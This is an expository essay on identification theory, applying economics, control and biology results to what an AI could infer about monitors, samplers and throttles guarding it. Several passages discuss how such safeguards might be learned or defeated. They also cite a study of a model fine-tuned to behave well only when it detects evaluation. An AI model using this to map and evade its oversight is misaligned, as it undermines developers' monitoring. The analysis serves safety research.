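# What an AI can and cannot infer about a defended system by watching it

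## What it means to learn a hidden mechanism by watching

An observer who watches a system from outside sees only some of its inputs and outputs and has to infer the rest. The identification problem, as economists and statisticians call it, is the question of what such an observer could ever infer. Economists met it in markets, where they had records of prices and quantities but not of what buyers and sellers intended. Biologists meet it when they try to estimate reaction rates from a few measurements. The theory is much older than modern AI, but it bears on AI safety because developers now put safeguards around capable models, and a safeguard's reliability may depend on what the model can find out about it.

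A *defended system* has safeguards, such as filters, monitors, audits and backups, and an observer can see only part of how it works. *Passive observation* means recording what the system does without choosing or influencing any of its inputs. An *intervention* means setting an input or an internal variable and seeing what follows. The theory of causal models defines the difference between observation and intervention precisely.

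People arguing about AI risk make opposite assumptions about what an AI can learn by watching, and both can be right about different safeguards. Some assume that a capable enough AI will know its safeguards. Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could arrive at general relativity from a little footage of an apple dropping is an extreme case. Others rely on the AI staying partly ignorant. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to pull off complex sabotage, in part because the model would have to avoid misjudging how intense and effective the monitoring was in each context. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company left certain weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of its next report to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

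### A gate, a sampler and a backup

In a toy example, a gate scores each incoming request and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. A sampler silently copies a random fraction of the requests that pass, say one in fifty, for people to review later. A backup acts only if the gate fails, for instance by crashing and letting everything through. The observer sees only the requests and whether each one passed.

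This description is simplified, but it resembles real safeguards. In February, Anthropic listed safeguards that included automatic monitors that block some risky actions by some coding agents, and an offline review of at least 10% of the prompts from most users of its coding tool. By August, the company was sampling different kinds of internal traffic at rates ranging from 0.02% for miscellaneous traffic to 100% for some agent outputs, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

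The gate leaves a visible trace with every request, but the sampler leaves none. Copied and uncopied requests look the same from outside, so the observer's log would be the same whether the sampler copied one request in two or didn't exist. The backup leaves a trace only if the gate fails while someone is watching, so until then the log is the same with or without a backup.

Silence is a strong assumption, though. If copying a request delayed it by a millisecond and the observer recorded times, the log would depend on the sampling rate. Security researchers call an unintended signal like this a *side channel*. The log would also depend on the sampling rate if reviewers suspended an account the day after reading its requests.

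### Observational equivalence and identifiability

Let $m$ stand for a complete specification of the hidden mechanism: the scoring formula, the threshold, the sampling fraction, the presence or absence of a backup. Each $m$ fixes a probability distribution $P_m$ over everything the observer could record. Two mechanisms $m$ and $m'$ are *observationally equivalent* if $P_m = P_{m'}$. Now take some feature of the mechanism, $C(m)$, such as the sampling fraction. Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, define the feature as identified, or *identifiable*, if

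$$P_m = P_{m'} \;\Rightarrow\; C(m) = C(m')$$

for all the mechanisms that the observer considers possible. A single counterexample is enough to sink a feature. Take one system that copies one passed request in fifty and another, alike in every other respect, that copies one in two. The distributions are equal, the fractions are not, and so the sampling fraction is not identifiable from this log.

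The economist Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, illustrated the idea with a fraud. Imagine a market with a straight demand line and a straight supply line, both of which shift about at random from one period to the next. The observer records only the price $p$ and the quantity $q$ at which the lines cross:

$$q + \alpha p + \varepsilon = u \;\text{ (demand)}, \qquad q + \gamma p + \eta = v \;\text{ (supply)}$$

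Here $u$ and $v$ are the unseen shifts. Suppose someone who knows the true equations adds two thirds of the first to one third of the second and presents the result as the demand equation. This equation is wrong, but it has the same form as the true one, and every pair of price and quantity that satisfies both true equations also satisfies it. As long as it slopes the way a demand line should, no amount of market data will reveal the error unless the observer knows something more about how the two kinds of shift are related.

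Koopmans then added rainfall, which affects the supply of a crop but not the demand for it. Any mixture of the two equations now includes rainfall, so the prankster can no longer pass one off as the demand equation, though he can still pass one off as the supply equation. If rainfall turns out not to affect the crop, the observer again cannot identify either equation. Identifiability therefore depends on what the observer can safely assume, and someone who already knows a good deal about how a system is built can learn more from the same log.

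Even the gate, the visible part of the toy system, is not fully identifiable. If every score and the threshold were doubled, the gate would block exactly the same requests. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from biological modelling. In the formula $\theta_1 \exp(\theta_2 x + \theta_3)$, the first and third parameters affect the output only through the combination $\theta_1 \exp(\theta_3)$, so an observer can learn that combination but not $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ separately.

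Someone trying to get past the gate probably doesn't care which mechanism is behind it. They need to know which requests it blocks, and the log does contain information about that. A system is therefore not safe from observers just because its mechanism is not identifiable. Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols*, makes the general point that a quantity can be identifiable when the structure beneath it is not, as long as the remaining ambiguity does not change that quantity. The ambiguity can also matter a great deal. In Zhang's smallest example, a process runs over four time steps, and the observer records its value at the first step and the average over all four. Two different patterns of correlation between the steps give the same distribution for these records. Measurements at the second and third steps would account for 68% of the variation in the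 average under one pattern and 83% under the other. An observer could not tell which figure is correct, even with unlimited data of the original kind.

An observer has *partially identified* a feature when they can narrow it to a set of possible values, but more data of the same kind cannot narrow it to one. Suppose the observer knows the gate's scoring formula, and no request in ordinary traffic ever scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Requests that score 0.6 pass, and the gate stops those that score 0.8. The threshold is somewhere in between, and another year of the same traffic would not narrow the range. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) call the set of values that remain consistent with the data and the assumptions the identification region.

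*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) gives a similar example from medicine. Researchers took blood from 787 people to estimate how common HIV was. The results were positive for 52 people, negative for 699 and missing for 36. Depending on how many of the missing results were positive, between 6.6% and 11.2% of the sample was infected. A larger study with the same proportion of missing results would estimate both ends of that range more precisely but would not close the gap between them.

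### What Bayes' rule implies

The consequence for a very capable observer follows from Bayes' rule in one line. Let $D$ be the observer's whole record, and let $\pi(m)$ be the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to mechanism $m$ before seeing any of it. Then

$$\frac{P(m \mid D)}{P(m' \mid D)} \;=\; \frac{P_m(D)}{P_{m'}(D)} \cdot \frac{\pi(m)}{\pi(m')}$$

The left side is the odds between the two mechanisms after the data, and the last fraction is the odds before. The middle fraction measures how much better one mechanism predicts the record than the other. If the two are observationally equivalent, that fraction equals one for every record they could produce, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. An observer who starts at three to one that the sampler takes one request in fifty rather than one in two will still be at three to one, however many requests it watches.

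The derivation places no limit on the observer's computing power or ingenuity. The formula already describes an ideal reasoner who uses all the information in $D$. Greater intelligence can supply a better prior and bring a real observer closer to the ideal use of the data, but it cannot make the middle fraction differ from one.

This result is narrower than it may sound. It fixes the odds between equivalent mechanisms, but the observer's overall belief about an unidentifiable feature can still move. Suppose the observer thinks that operators who set a strict gate usually review a lot of traffic too, and then sees from the blocked requests that this gate is strict:

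| Mechanism | Before watching | After seeing a strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict gate, heavy sampling | 40% | 80% |
| Strict gate, light sampling | 10% | 20% |
| Lenient gate, heavy sampling | 10% | 0% |
| Lenient gate, light sampling | 40% | 0% |

The probability of heavy sampling has risen from 50% to 80%, although the sampler left no trace. The odds between the two strict-gate mechanisms are still four to one, so the whole increase came from the observer's assumption about operators. Someone who assumed that a strict gate makes operators lazy about review would have lowered the probability by the same amount on the same evidence, and no amount of further traffic would show which observer was right.

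Statisticians have described this with varying care. Poirier (1998) wrote in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* that there is no "Bayesian free lunch", because a full prior always allows an analysis to go ahead, but for some quantities the prior and posterior will be identical. Dufour and Hsiao go further and hold that data can be informative about a parameter only if it is identified. The table shows that this is too strong as a claim about overall beliefs. *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an introduction to Bayesian statistics, avoids the problem with a conditional definition, under which a parameter is nonidentifiable if, given the rest of the model, the data add nothing to prior knowledge of it.

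Gustafson's HIV study shows how misleading the movement can be in practice. Data on who tested positive cannot be used to test the assumption that results went missing at random. Still, when he compared a model that made the assumption with one that did not, the data favoured the assumption by a factor of 3.73, enough to raise a 50% probability to 79%. The factor depends only on how many results were missing and how likely each model's prior had made that number, so it gives no information about why they were missing.

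How well an AI can infer a hidden mechanism therefore depends heavily on its prior. A model that has read widely about how companies build monitoring might guess a sampling rate well, even if the traffic it watches contains no evidence of the sampler. A model may also have read the actual rate. Anthropic published its August sampling rates, and a model trained on that document would not need to watch anything to know them. Withholding details from training data is meant to keep a model from forming a good prior, and it makes most sense for features that the model could not discover by watching.

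The derivation holds regardless of who is watching whom. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the same definition to people testing whether an AI model is aligned, meaning that it has the aims its developers intended. If the model can tell that it is being tested rather than used (*evaluation awareness*), good behaviour in the tests is compatible with a set of different hypotheses about how it behaves elsewhere. To show that such a model can exist, he fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt carried explicit signs of an evaluation and to behave differently when equivalent prompts lacked them. Testers can do more than observe passively because they choose their own prompts, but this does not help them if those prompts never include the conditions under which the hypotheses predict different behaviour.

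### Three causes of failure

An observer may fail to work out a safeguard because the data do not contain the answer, because there are too few data, or because finding the answer in the data would take too much computation. These problems call for different remedies, but arguments about superintelligence often do not distinguish them.

The observer cannot infer the sampling fraction from the data, however much they collect. Koopmans isolated this kind of failure by supposing that the observer knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and asking what would still be unknown. In work on biological models, Preston and colleagues call a model *structurally identifiable* if its parameters could be recovered from unlimited, noise-free data. If a model fails this test, they write, there is no point in attempting the inference, and one has to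 change the model or the experiment. For the threshold hidden between 0.6 and 0.8, an observer who can send a request that scores 0.7 will halve the range. But sending requests will not reveal a truly silent sampler, so the observer needs another kind of measurement or a look at the code.

Having too little data is a much less lasting obstacle. Suppose the observer knows the scoring formula, and ordinary requests have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. After $n$ requests, the gap between the highest score that passed and the lowest score that the gate blocked will be about $2/n$ wide on average, so 0.02 after a hundred requests and 0.0002 after ten thousand. Watching more requests is enough to overcome this obstacle, and an observer who makes better use of each request needs fewer of them.

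Limited computation is a separate obstacle, because an observer can have enough data to identify a mechanism and still be unable to find it. Suppose the gate also rejects a tenth of all harmless requests, chosen by a cipher with a secret 128-bit key. Several hundred recorded decisions would very probably fit only one key, so the key is identifiable. But if the cipher is sound, no method of finding the key is much better than trying the roughly $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possibilities. Bayes' rule describes an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation, which no physical reasoner has, however intelligent it is, though a physical reasoner might find a flaw in the cipher that people had missed.

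Zhang draws a similar division for prediction from incomplete records. Better models can make up for the limits of the learner and larger datasets for a small sample, but if the way of observing leaves out the relevant information, one has to observe something else. If a current model studies a log and cannot say how a filter works, we cannot tell from that alone whether the model was too weak, the log too short, or the information absent. A stronger model might succeed in the first case, and a longer log would help in the second. To show that the information is absent, someone has to give two mechanisms that would have produced the same log.

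## Internal parts that leave no separate trace in the output

Koopmans found his two indistinguishable mechanisms by ingenuity. Control engineers and mathematical biologists later developed a routine way to find such mechanisms in systems that obey differential equations. Bellman and Åström introduced the concept of structural identifiability in *On Structural Identifiability* (1970). They asked how much one can learn about a system's internal structure from its inputs and outputs, and which experiments would determine the internal couplings uniquely. They paid particular attention to compartmental models, in which something moves between a few containers.

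### Eliminating the hidden compartment

The standard example is a drug that passes between the blood and the tissues, but the same equations roughly describe a two-stage review process in a defended system. Alerts arrive at an automated triage stage (compartment 1), which passes some of them to human analysts (compartment 2). The analysts send some cases back to triage, and only triage can close an alert for good. Let $x_1$ be the number of alerts in triage, $x_2$ the number of cases open with analysts, and $u$ the rate at which new alerts arrive. If each flow is proportional to the number waiting, then

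$$\dot{x}_1 = -(a_{01} + a_{21})\,x_1 + a_{12}\,x_2 + u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = a_{21}\,x_1 - a_{12}\,x_2$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The second subscript of each rate is where the alerts come from and the first is where they go, with 0 for outside, so $a_{01}$ is the rate at which triage closes alerts. Modellers call this a leak.

Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, analyses these equations under several measurement schemes. In the least favourable one, no new alerts arrive, and the observer sees only the analysts' caseload, $y = x_2$, without knowing how many alerts were in triage at the start. To find out what the observer can learn, one first solves the second equation for the hidden quantity:

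$$x_1 = \frac{\dot{y} + a_{12}\,y}{a_{21}}$$

Putting this and its derivative into the first equation, multiplying through by $a_{21}$ and collecting terms gives

$$\ddot{y} = -s\,\dot{y} - p\,y$$

where $s$ is the sum of all three rates and $p$ is the product $a_{01}a_{12}$. This is the *input-output equation*. It contains nothing hidden, and the three rates enter only through $s$ and $p$. The observer can therefore learn this sum and this product, and nothing else about the rates.

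In each of these three systems the sum is 6 and the product is 2:

| System | $a_{01}$ | $a_{12}$ | $a_{21}$ | Alerts in triage at the start | Alerts in triage per open case, late on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.55 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 20 | 2.43 |

If the analysts start with no cases, the caseload follows exactly the same curve in all three. It rises and then falls as the difference of two exponentials, with decay rates of about 0.35 and 5.65. But the triage queues differ, and late in the record C has more than ten times as many alerts in triage as B.

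Infinitely many other systems have the same sum and product. The observer can still partially identify the rates, because none of them can be negative. The closing rate $a_{01}$ must lie between about 0.35 and 5.65, and $a_{21}$ cannot exceed about 3.17.

A quantity is *globally identifiable* if only one value is compatible with a perfect record, *locally identifiable* if finitely many values are, and *non-identifiable* if the compatible values form a continuum. Here, none of the three rates is even locally identifiable, but their sum is globally identifiable. These definitions hold for almost all parameter values and starting states, and in the exceptional cases the observer may learn less. If system A started with 0.55 alerts in triage for each open case, the faster exponential would be missing from the record, and the observer would learn one number instead of two.

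### What a known input adds

Now suppose that new alerts do arrive and the observer knows $u$. They don't have to choose the input themselves, as long as it varies enough. The same elimination gives

$$\ddot{y} = -s\,\dot{y} - p\,y + a_{21}\,u$$

The new coefficient gives the observer $a_{21}$ on its own, and its value of 3 rules out system C. The other two rates then add up to 3 and multiply to 2, so they are the roots of $z^2 - 3z + 2 = 0$, which are 1 and 2. But the record doesn't show which is which. Triage may close alerts at a rate of 1 while analysts return cases at a rate of 2, or the other way round, so both rates are locally but not globally identifiable.

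The observer does better by watching triage instead. With $y = x_1$, eliminating $x_2$ gives

$$\ddot{y} = -s\,\dot{y} - p\,y + \dot{u} + a_{12}\,u$$

Here one coefficient is $a_{12}$ alone. Dividing the product by it gives $a_{01}$, and the sum then gives $a_{21}$, so all three rates are globally identifiable. Alsammani shows that this holds even if an unknown constant scales the input. Without the input, watching triage reveals no more about the rates than watching the analysts, since the terms in $y$ are the same in both cases.

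For the same system, an observer with access to the incoming alerts and the triage queue can work out everything in this model, while one who sees only the analysts' desks during a quiet period cannot determine any of the rates.

### Symmetries

A symmetry is a change to the inside of a system that leaves its output unchanged. The symmetry that turns system A into system B swaps the rates $a_{01}$ and $a_{12}$ and replaces the hidden contents $x_1$ with $x_1 - x_2/3$, which is why the last column of the table drops from 0.55 to 0.22. In *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries*, Borgqvist, Browning and colleagues (2026) study continuous families of symmetries. They prove that the locally identifiable combinations of parameters are those that every such symmetry leaves unchanged.

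Scaling symmetries are especially common. *Observable functions of rational ODE models and how to find them* (Demin, Pogudin and Rackauckas, 2026) gives about the simplest case. A quantity $x$ grows at rate $\mu_1$, and the observer reads it through a gauge with an unknown scale $\mu_2$, so the reading is $y = \mu_2 x$. Doubling $x$ and halving $\mu_2$ leaves every reading unchanged, so the observer can work out the growth rate and the product $\mu_2 x$, but not $x$ itself.

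A standard model of HIV infection tracks uninfected target cells, infected cells and free virus, but doctors typically measure only the virus. The viral load would be the same if the body made twice as many target cells, there were twice as many cells of both kinds, and each infected cell produced half as much virus. It would also be the same if the rate at which the body clears virus and the rate at which infected cells die were swapped. Alsammani finds that knowing the starting number of target cells removes the first ambiguity, called a scaling symmetry, but that even measuring those cells continuously does not rule out the swap.

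Knowing from outside the record which of the two rates is larger settles the swap. Perelson and colleagues had estimated that a virus particle in the blood lasts about 0.3 days and a productively infected cell about 2.2 days, so clearance is presumably the faster process. In the review example, an observer who had read that triage usually closes alerts more slowly than analysts return them would choose system A over B, and would be right if this organisation were typical. Such rough knowledge helps much less with a continuous symmetry, where an inequality only narrows the range of possible values. A well-read AI would therefore have its biggest advantage where only a few candidates remain.

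### Parts that inputs cannot reach or outputs cannot show

Engineers usually write a linear system as

$$\dot{x} = Fx + Gu, \qquad y = Hx$$

where $x$ is now the list of all internal variables, the *state*, and $F$, $G$ and $H$ are matrices. Someone else could describe the same inside with different variables, $\tilde{x} = Tx$ for any invertible matrix $T$. The matrices become $TFT^{-1}$, $TG$ and $HT^{-1}$, and every input still produces the same output. With two internal variables, one input and one output, the three matrices have eight entries between them, but the input-output equation has only four coefficients. The four entries of $T$ account for the difference.

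The observer of the review process did better than this because they knew where alerts could go, which rules out most choices of $T$. *On Structural Identification* (Travis and Haddock, 1981) states that a system's parameters are identifiable if and only if no such change of variables turns it into a different system of the assumed form. This condition applies to systems in which the inputs can influence every internal variable and every internal variable affects the output.

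Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that any linear system can be divided into four parts, according to whether inputs can influence a part (*controllable*) and whether the part affects the output (*observable*). He also showed that if an experimenter starts with the system at rest, sends a sharp pulse into each input and records every output, the records determine the part that is both controllable and observable, up to a change of variables, but contain no information about the other three.

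Kalman's example is a circuit with an inductor in one branch and a capacitor in the other, matched so that the circuit has a constant resistance of one ohm. If it starts at rest, the current into it is always proportional to the voltage, so nobody could distinguish it from a plain one-ohm resistor by measuring at the terminals. The voltage stores energy in both components, but their effects on the current cancel. An extra, decaying current appears only if the circuit starts out unbalanced, and no voltage applied at the terminals can produce or remove that imbalance.

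A defended system could easily have an archive that fills up as requests arrive but never affects what happens to them. Like the silent copying of requests, this archive is controllable but unobservable. A timer that tightens a filter every night is observable but uncontrollable. A patient watcher could notice the timer, but Kalman's experimenter would miss it if it was idle during the test. Alsammani gives an epidemic model in which the only data are hospital admissions. The discharge rate doesn't affect these data, because the model assumes that patients in hospital infect nobody, so someone would have to count occupied beds to estimate it.

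If a system's equations change over time, an experimenter may be unable to determine even basic properties from its responses. Kalman notes that a system that settles down after a disturbance and one that doesn't can respond to pulses in the same way.

### What the observer can still predict

The observer can still predict the analysts' caseload. The sum and the product are enough to extend the curve, so someone who wants to know when the analysts will be least busy can ignore the difference between systems A, B and C. More generally, as Alsammani points out, the data determine any prediction that depends on the parameters only through identifiable combinations. In a range of epidemic models, these predictions include the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible.

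Predictions about hidden quantities are less reliable. Alsammani simulated a model of a waterborne disease with two sets of parameters and matched starting conditions. The curves of new infections differed by less than $10^{-13}$, which is rounding error, but the number of people infected at a given time differed by up to 9% of the population.

A change in the system can also make predictions that used to agree diverge. Suppose triage had stopped closing alerts at the start of the record, with the same queues as in the table. Alerts could then only circulate, and the analysts' caseload would settle at 6 in system A, 7.5 in B and about 5.5 in C. Preston and colleagues warn modellers that a parameter with no effect on the fit can become critical under new conditions. This is a serious problem for anyone who studies a safeguard in order to defeat it, because disabling part of the safeguard changes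 the conditions.

However, an observer who is watching when someone else changes the system can learn a lot. If the operators of system A halve the closing rate from 1 to 0.5, the observer, still with no input to go on, sees the sum fall from 6 to 5.5 and the product from 2 to 1. The sum falls by as much as $a_{01}$ does, and the product by $a_{12}$ times as much, so $a_{12}$ is $1/0.5 = 2$. The other rates follow, which removes the ambiguity. This is a *natural experiment*, a change made by others that serves the observer as an intervention. Alsammani has a similar result for a drug with a known infusion, where a second trial helps if an inhibitor changes the elimination rate, but not if it repeats the first trial unchanged.

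The calculation works only if the observer knows that nothing but the closing rate changed. Operators make this easy to know when they adjust one setting at a time and announce each change.

### What software can decide

Meshkat and Shiu (2025), in *Structural Identifiability of Compartmental Models*, call structural identifiability "in some sense, a solved problem". If a model is not too large, a researcher can enter its equations and the measured quantities into a program that finds which parameters are identifiable. One such program, the free package StructuralIdentifiability.jl, took less than a fifth of a second on a laptop for each of the small models that Alsammani timed. It also finds the identifiable combinations of parameters, and Demin and colleagues have extended it to find every combination of parameters and hidden states that an observer could reconstruct.

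Larger models can be much slower, though size is a poor predictor of running time. In the developers' published benchmarks, a drug model with four variables took about 400 seconds and a cell-signalling model with twelve took about 40. Another signalling model, with fifteen, had not finished after five hours.

The programs can also be wrong, because the coefficients of an input-output equation are usually, but not always, identifiable. Suppose an observer measures a constant quantity $x$ as 1 and $\theta x + \theta^2$ as 6. Then $\theta$ could be 2 or −3, even though it is a coefficient in the input-output equation. An older program, DAISY, assumes the coefficients are identifiable and reports that $\theta$ has a unique value. StructuralIdentifiability.jl checks whether they are, and warns the user that its answer assumes more than one experiment.

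A more basic limitation is that these programs treat the researcher's equations as correct. With a known input and a view of triage, all three rates of the review process were identifiable, but only on the assumption that triage alone closes alerts. Suppose instead that analysts close cases at a rate of 0.5 and triage never closes any, with $a_{12} = 1.5$ and $a_{21} = 4$. The triage queue then responds to every input exactly as it does in system A. If an observer assumed the wrong arrangement, the software would report that the model was identifiable and the model would fit the data perfectly, but the observer would be wrong about who closes alerts. If they allowed for both possibilities, the software would report that the model was not identifiable. This agrees with a theorem that Meshkat and Shiu describe, which says that models of this type with one input and one output cannot be identifiable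 if they have more than one leak.

Meshkat and Shiu observe that biologists often don't know which flows exist, and whether a parameter is identifiable can depend heavily on which flows they assume. One analysis of 255 variants of a Covid transmission model found that some parameters were identifiable in most variants, but none were identifiable in all of them. An outsider studying someone else's safeguards would probably know even less about which connections to include.

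An observer might try to avoid the problem by letting a neural network learn the unknown parts. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, show why this can make matters worse. Take a substance $X$ that promotes its own production and also decays:

$$\dot{X} = f(X) - dX$$

If both the function $f$ and the decay rate $d$ are unknown, raising $d by any amount and adding that amount times $X$ to $f$ leaves the behaviour unchanged. Perfect data determine only the total on the right-hand side of the equation, so the network could predict $X$ perfectly with the wrong decay rate. Loman and colleagues also consider a model in which the network has to learn every equation from scratch. In that model, the data determine the equations if and only if the observer can see every internal variable.

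## How normal operation and feedback hide a system's responses

An observer who knew the flow of alerts into the review process could work out some or all of the process's rates if the flow varied enough. In normal operation, a system's inputs may hardly vary, or they may vary only because a controller adjusts them in response to the output. Either way, an observer can have years of data and still not know how the system would respond to anything new. Engineers who need to model a machine therefore often disturb it on purpose.

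Suppose a service holds suspicious requests in a queue for human review. Let $y(t)$ be the length of the queue in hour $t$, measured from its usual level, and $u(t)$ the number of requests the service admits in that hour, measured from the usual number. A simple model is

$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t) + e(t)$$

Here $a$ is the share of any excess that is still in the queue an hour later, $b$ is the share of extra requests that end up in the queue, and $e(t)$ is random variation.

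If the service admits ten extra requests every hour and nothing random happens, the queue settles at $10b/(1-a)$ above its usual level. This is 50 both when $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$ and when $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.25$. The observer learns only the *steady-state gain* $b/(1-a)$, which is 5 in both cases. But if the service admitted another ten requests for a single hour, the queue would grow by 5 in the first system and by 2.5 in the second.

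Random variation helps here. After a chance burst, the excess shrinks by 10% an hour in the first system and by 5% in the second, so the observer can work out $a$ from the recovery and then $b$ from the gain.

### How much an input has to vary

To check whether a recorded input $u(1), \dots, u(T)$ is varied enough, engineers cut it into overlapping windows of length $K$ and make each window a column of a matrix:

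$$H_K(u) = \begin{bmatrix} u(1) & u(2) & \cdots & u(T-K+1) \\ u(2) & u(3) & \cdots & u(T-K+2) \\ \vdots & \vdots & & \vdots \\ u(K) & u(K+1) & \cdots & u(T) \end{bmatrix}$$

The input is *persistently exciting* of order $K$ if this matrix has full row rank, meaning no row is a weighted sum of the others. A constant input has only order 1, because all the rows are the same. A sine wave has order 2, because each value follows from the previous two. So if traffic follows a perfectly smooth daily cycle, even a year of it is not very informative. *Identifiability and informative experiments in open and closed-loop identification* (Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković) uses a closely related measure, the number of frequencies at which the input has power.

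*A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) proved what engineers call Willems' fundamental lemma, which applies to linear systems whose equations don't change over time. Suppose such a system has $n$ internal variables that the input can influence, and the record is free of noise. If the input is rich enough, specifically persistently exciting of order $L + n$, then every stretch of behaviour of length $L$ that the system could produce is a weighted sum of the length-$L$ windows in the record.

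With such a record, an observer can predict the system's response to an input it has never received, without writing down a model. The observer looks for a weighted sum of recorded windows that matches the system's recent past followed by the planned input. Applying the same weights to the recorded outputs gives the prediction, as long as the recent past used is long enough to determine the system's internal state.

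Willems and colleagues found it "somewhat surprising" that the input's order of excitation has to exceed the window length $L$. The extra $n$ is there for starting states where a lower order would fail. According to *A note on input signal generators* (2026), an input of order below $L$ always fails, one between $L$ and $L + n$ generally fails for some starting states, and one of order $L + n$ or more always works. *A new perspective on Willems' fundamental lemma* (2025) proves that no weaker condition on the input is enough for every controllable system of the same size.

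For a system with two internal variables, one input and one output, the formula in Willems and colleagues' paper gives a data requirement of only nine exact readings. Nine such readings of the incoming alerts and the analysts' caseload could therefore be enough to predict how the caseload would respond to any future flow of alerts. They would still not distinguish system A from system B, because a rich input cannot fix a failure of structural identifiability.

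### When the input depends on the output

Now suppose the service admits fewer requests when the queue is too long, and more when it is short:

$$u(t) = -k\,y(t)$$

Engineers call this arrangement a *closed loop*, because the system's input is computed from its own output. Putting the rule into the first equation gives

$$y(t+1) = (a - bk)\,y(t) + e(t)$$

Chance bursts revealed $a$ when the intake was constant, but now they reveal only $a - bk$. Suppose $k = 1$, so that the service admits one fewer request for each request above the queue's usual level. If the queue is 10 above that level and $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, then 9 of the 10 would still be there an hour later, but the service has kept out 5 others, so the queue is only 4 above its usual level. If $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, then 7 would still be there and the service has kept out 3, so the queue is again 4 above its usual level.

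| Throttle | Share of excess left after an hour, $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.5$ | Share of excess left after an hour, $a = 0.7$, $b = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Off | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With $k = 1$, no amount of watching can tell the two systems apart, but the difference would matter to someone planning to flood the reviewers. If the throttle failed, about 53 of 100 extra requests added in a burst would still be in the queue after six hours in the first system, but only about 12 in the second. With the throttle working, less than one would remain in either.

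Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, used an example of this form to clear up what they called "some confusion" among engineers about data from controlled systems. In the notation used here, adding any amount $\gamma$ to $b$ and $\gamma k$ to $a$ leaves the fit unchanged. The observer can work out $k$ by dividing admissions by queue length, but knowing $k$ doesn't resolve this ambiguity. An observer who knows $a$ from some other source can work out $b$.

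Random bursts drive the input in this example, so it is persistently exciting at any order. Willems' lemma still doesn't apply, because it doesn't cover systems with unrecorded bursts. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) explains that when the observer can see the whole state, the data determine the system if and only if the records of state and input, stacked on top of each other, have full row rank. Here the input row is $-k$ times the state row, however long the record is, so the data don't determine the system.

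A plot of queue length against admissions in the same hour gives points on a line with slope $-1/k$, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that admitting more requests shortens the queue. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that correlation and spectral methods, which don't require causes to come before effects, return the inverse of the controller instead of a model of the system.

Closed-loop data, recorded while a system's controller is running, are common. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) suggests that the most common reason is that people recorded the system during normal operation. Switching off a controller is also often expensive or dangerous. In one of Gustavsson and colleagues' laboratory experiments, a ball on a tilting bar would have rolled off almost at once without control.

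### What makes a controlled system identifiable

One change of controller is enough to find $a$ and $b$ for the queue. If the service moves from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$, the observer sees the remaining share go from 0.4 to −0.1. Then $a - b = 0.4$ and $a - 2b = -0.1$, so $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$. Gustavsson and colleagues proved that switching between two suitably different linear controllers is enough for any linear system with one input and one output, if each controller is used for a lasting share of the time and the loop contains a delay. Systems with more inputs than outputs need more controllers, and one with three inputs and one output needs at least four.

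A throttle that starts only when the queue is 20 above its usual level acts like two controllers, one of which does nothing. The observer can work out $a$ from the hours when the throttle is idle, and then $b$ from the hours when it is active. Many real safeguards have thresholds like this, so the perfectly proportional throttle is something of a worst case for the observer.

A second way is to add an outside signal to the input. Suppose the queue is 10 above its usual level, so the throttle cuts admissions by 10, and a network fault cuts them by another 40. Apart from random variation, the queue will be 16 below its usual level an hour later if $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$, but only 8 below if $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$. The observer doesn't have to cause the fault or know about it, as long as they record both admissions and the queue. According to Gustavsson and colleagues' theorem, if there are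 as many independent outside signals as inputs, and they vary enough, the form of the linear feedback no longer matters.

Their paper describes a test on a fully loaded supertanker in the Indian Ocean. The first run lasted 78 minutes and had no feedback. In the second, which lasted 59 minutes, a proportional controller steered the ship while the experimenters added a disturbance to the rudder. The two runs produced similar and about equally accurate models of how the ship responds to its rudder, even though the variance of the heading was only a quarter as large in the second run.

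Later work has extended this approach to observers who know less. Al-Tawaha, Jin and Aljanaideh (2026), in *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models*, show that an observer who knows the injected signal can identify the system without knowing the controller. The error falls roughly with the square root of the number of samples, but some controllers that keep a system stable also greatly increase the number of samples needed. Okajima (2026), in *Closed-Loop Identification of Periodically Time-Varying Systems via Cyclic Reformulation*, identifies systems whose equations change in a regular cycle, including unstable ones, from records that include the reference signal the controller is trying to follow. Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković (2009), in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, showed that for systems with several inputs, exciting only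 some of the reference signals can be enough.

An observer may need neither a switch nor an outside signal if the controller is slow or complicated. Suppose the throttle responds to the queue as it was an hour earlier, so that $u(t) = -k\,y(t-1)$. Then

$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) - bk\,y(t-1) + e(t)$$

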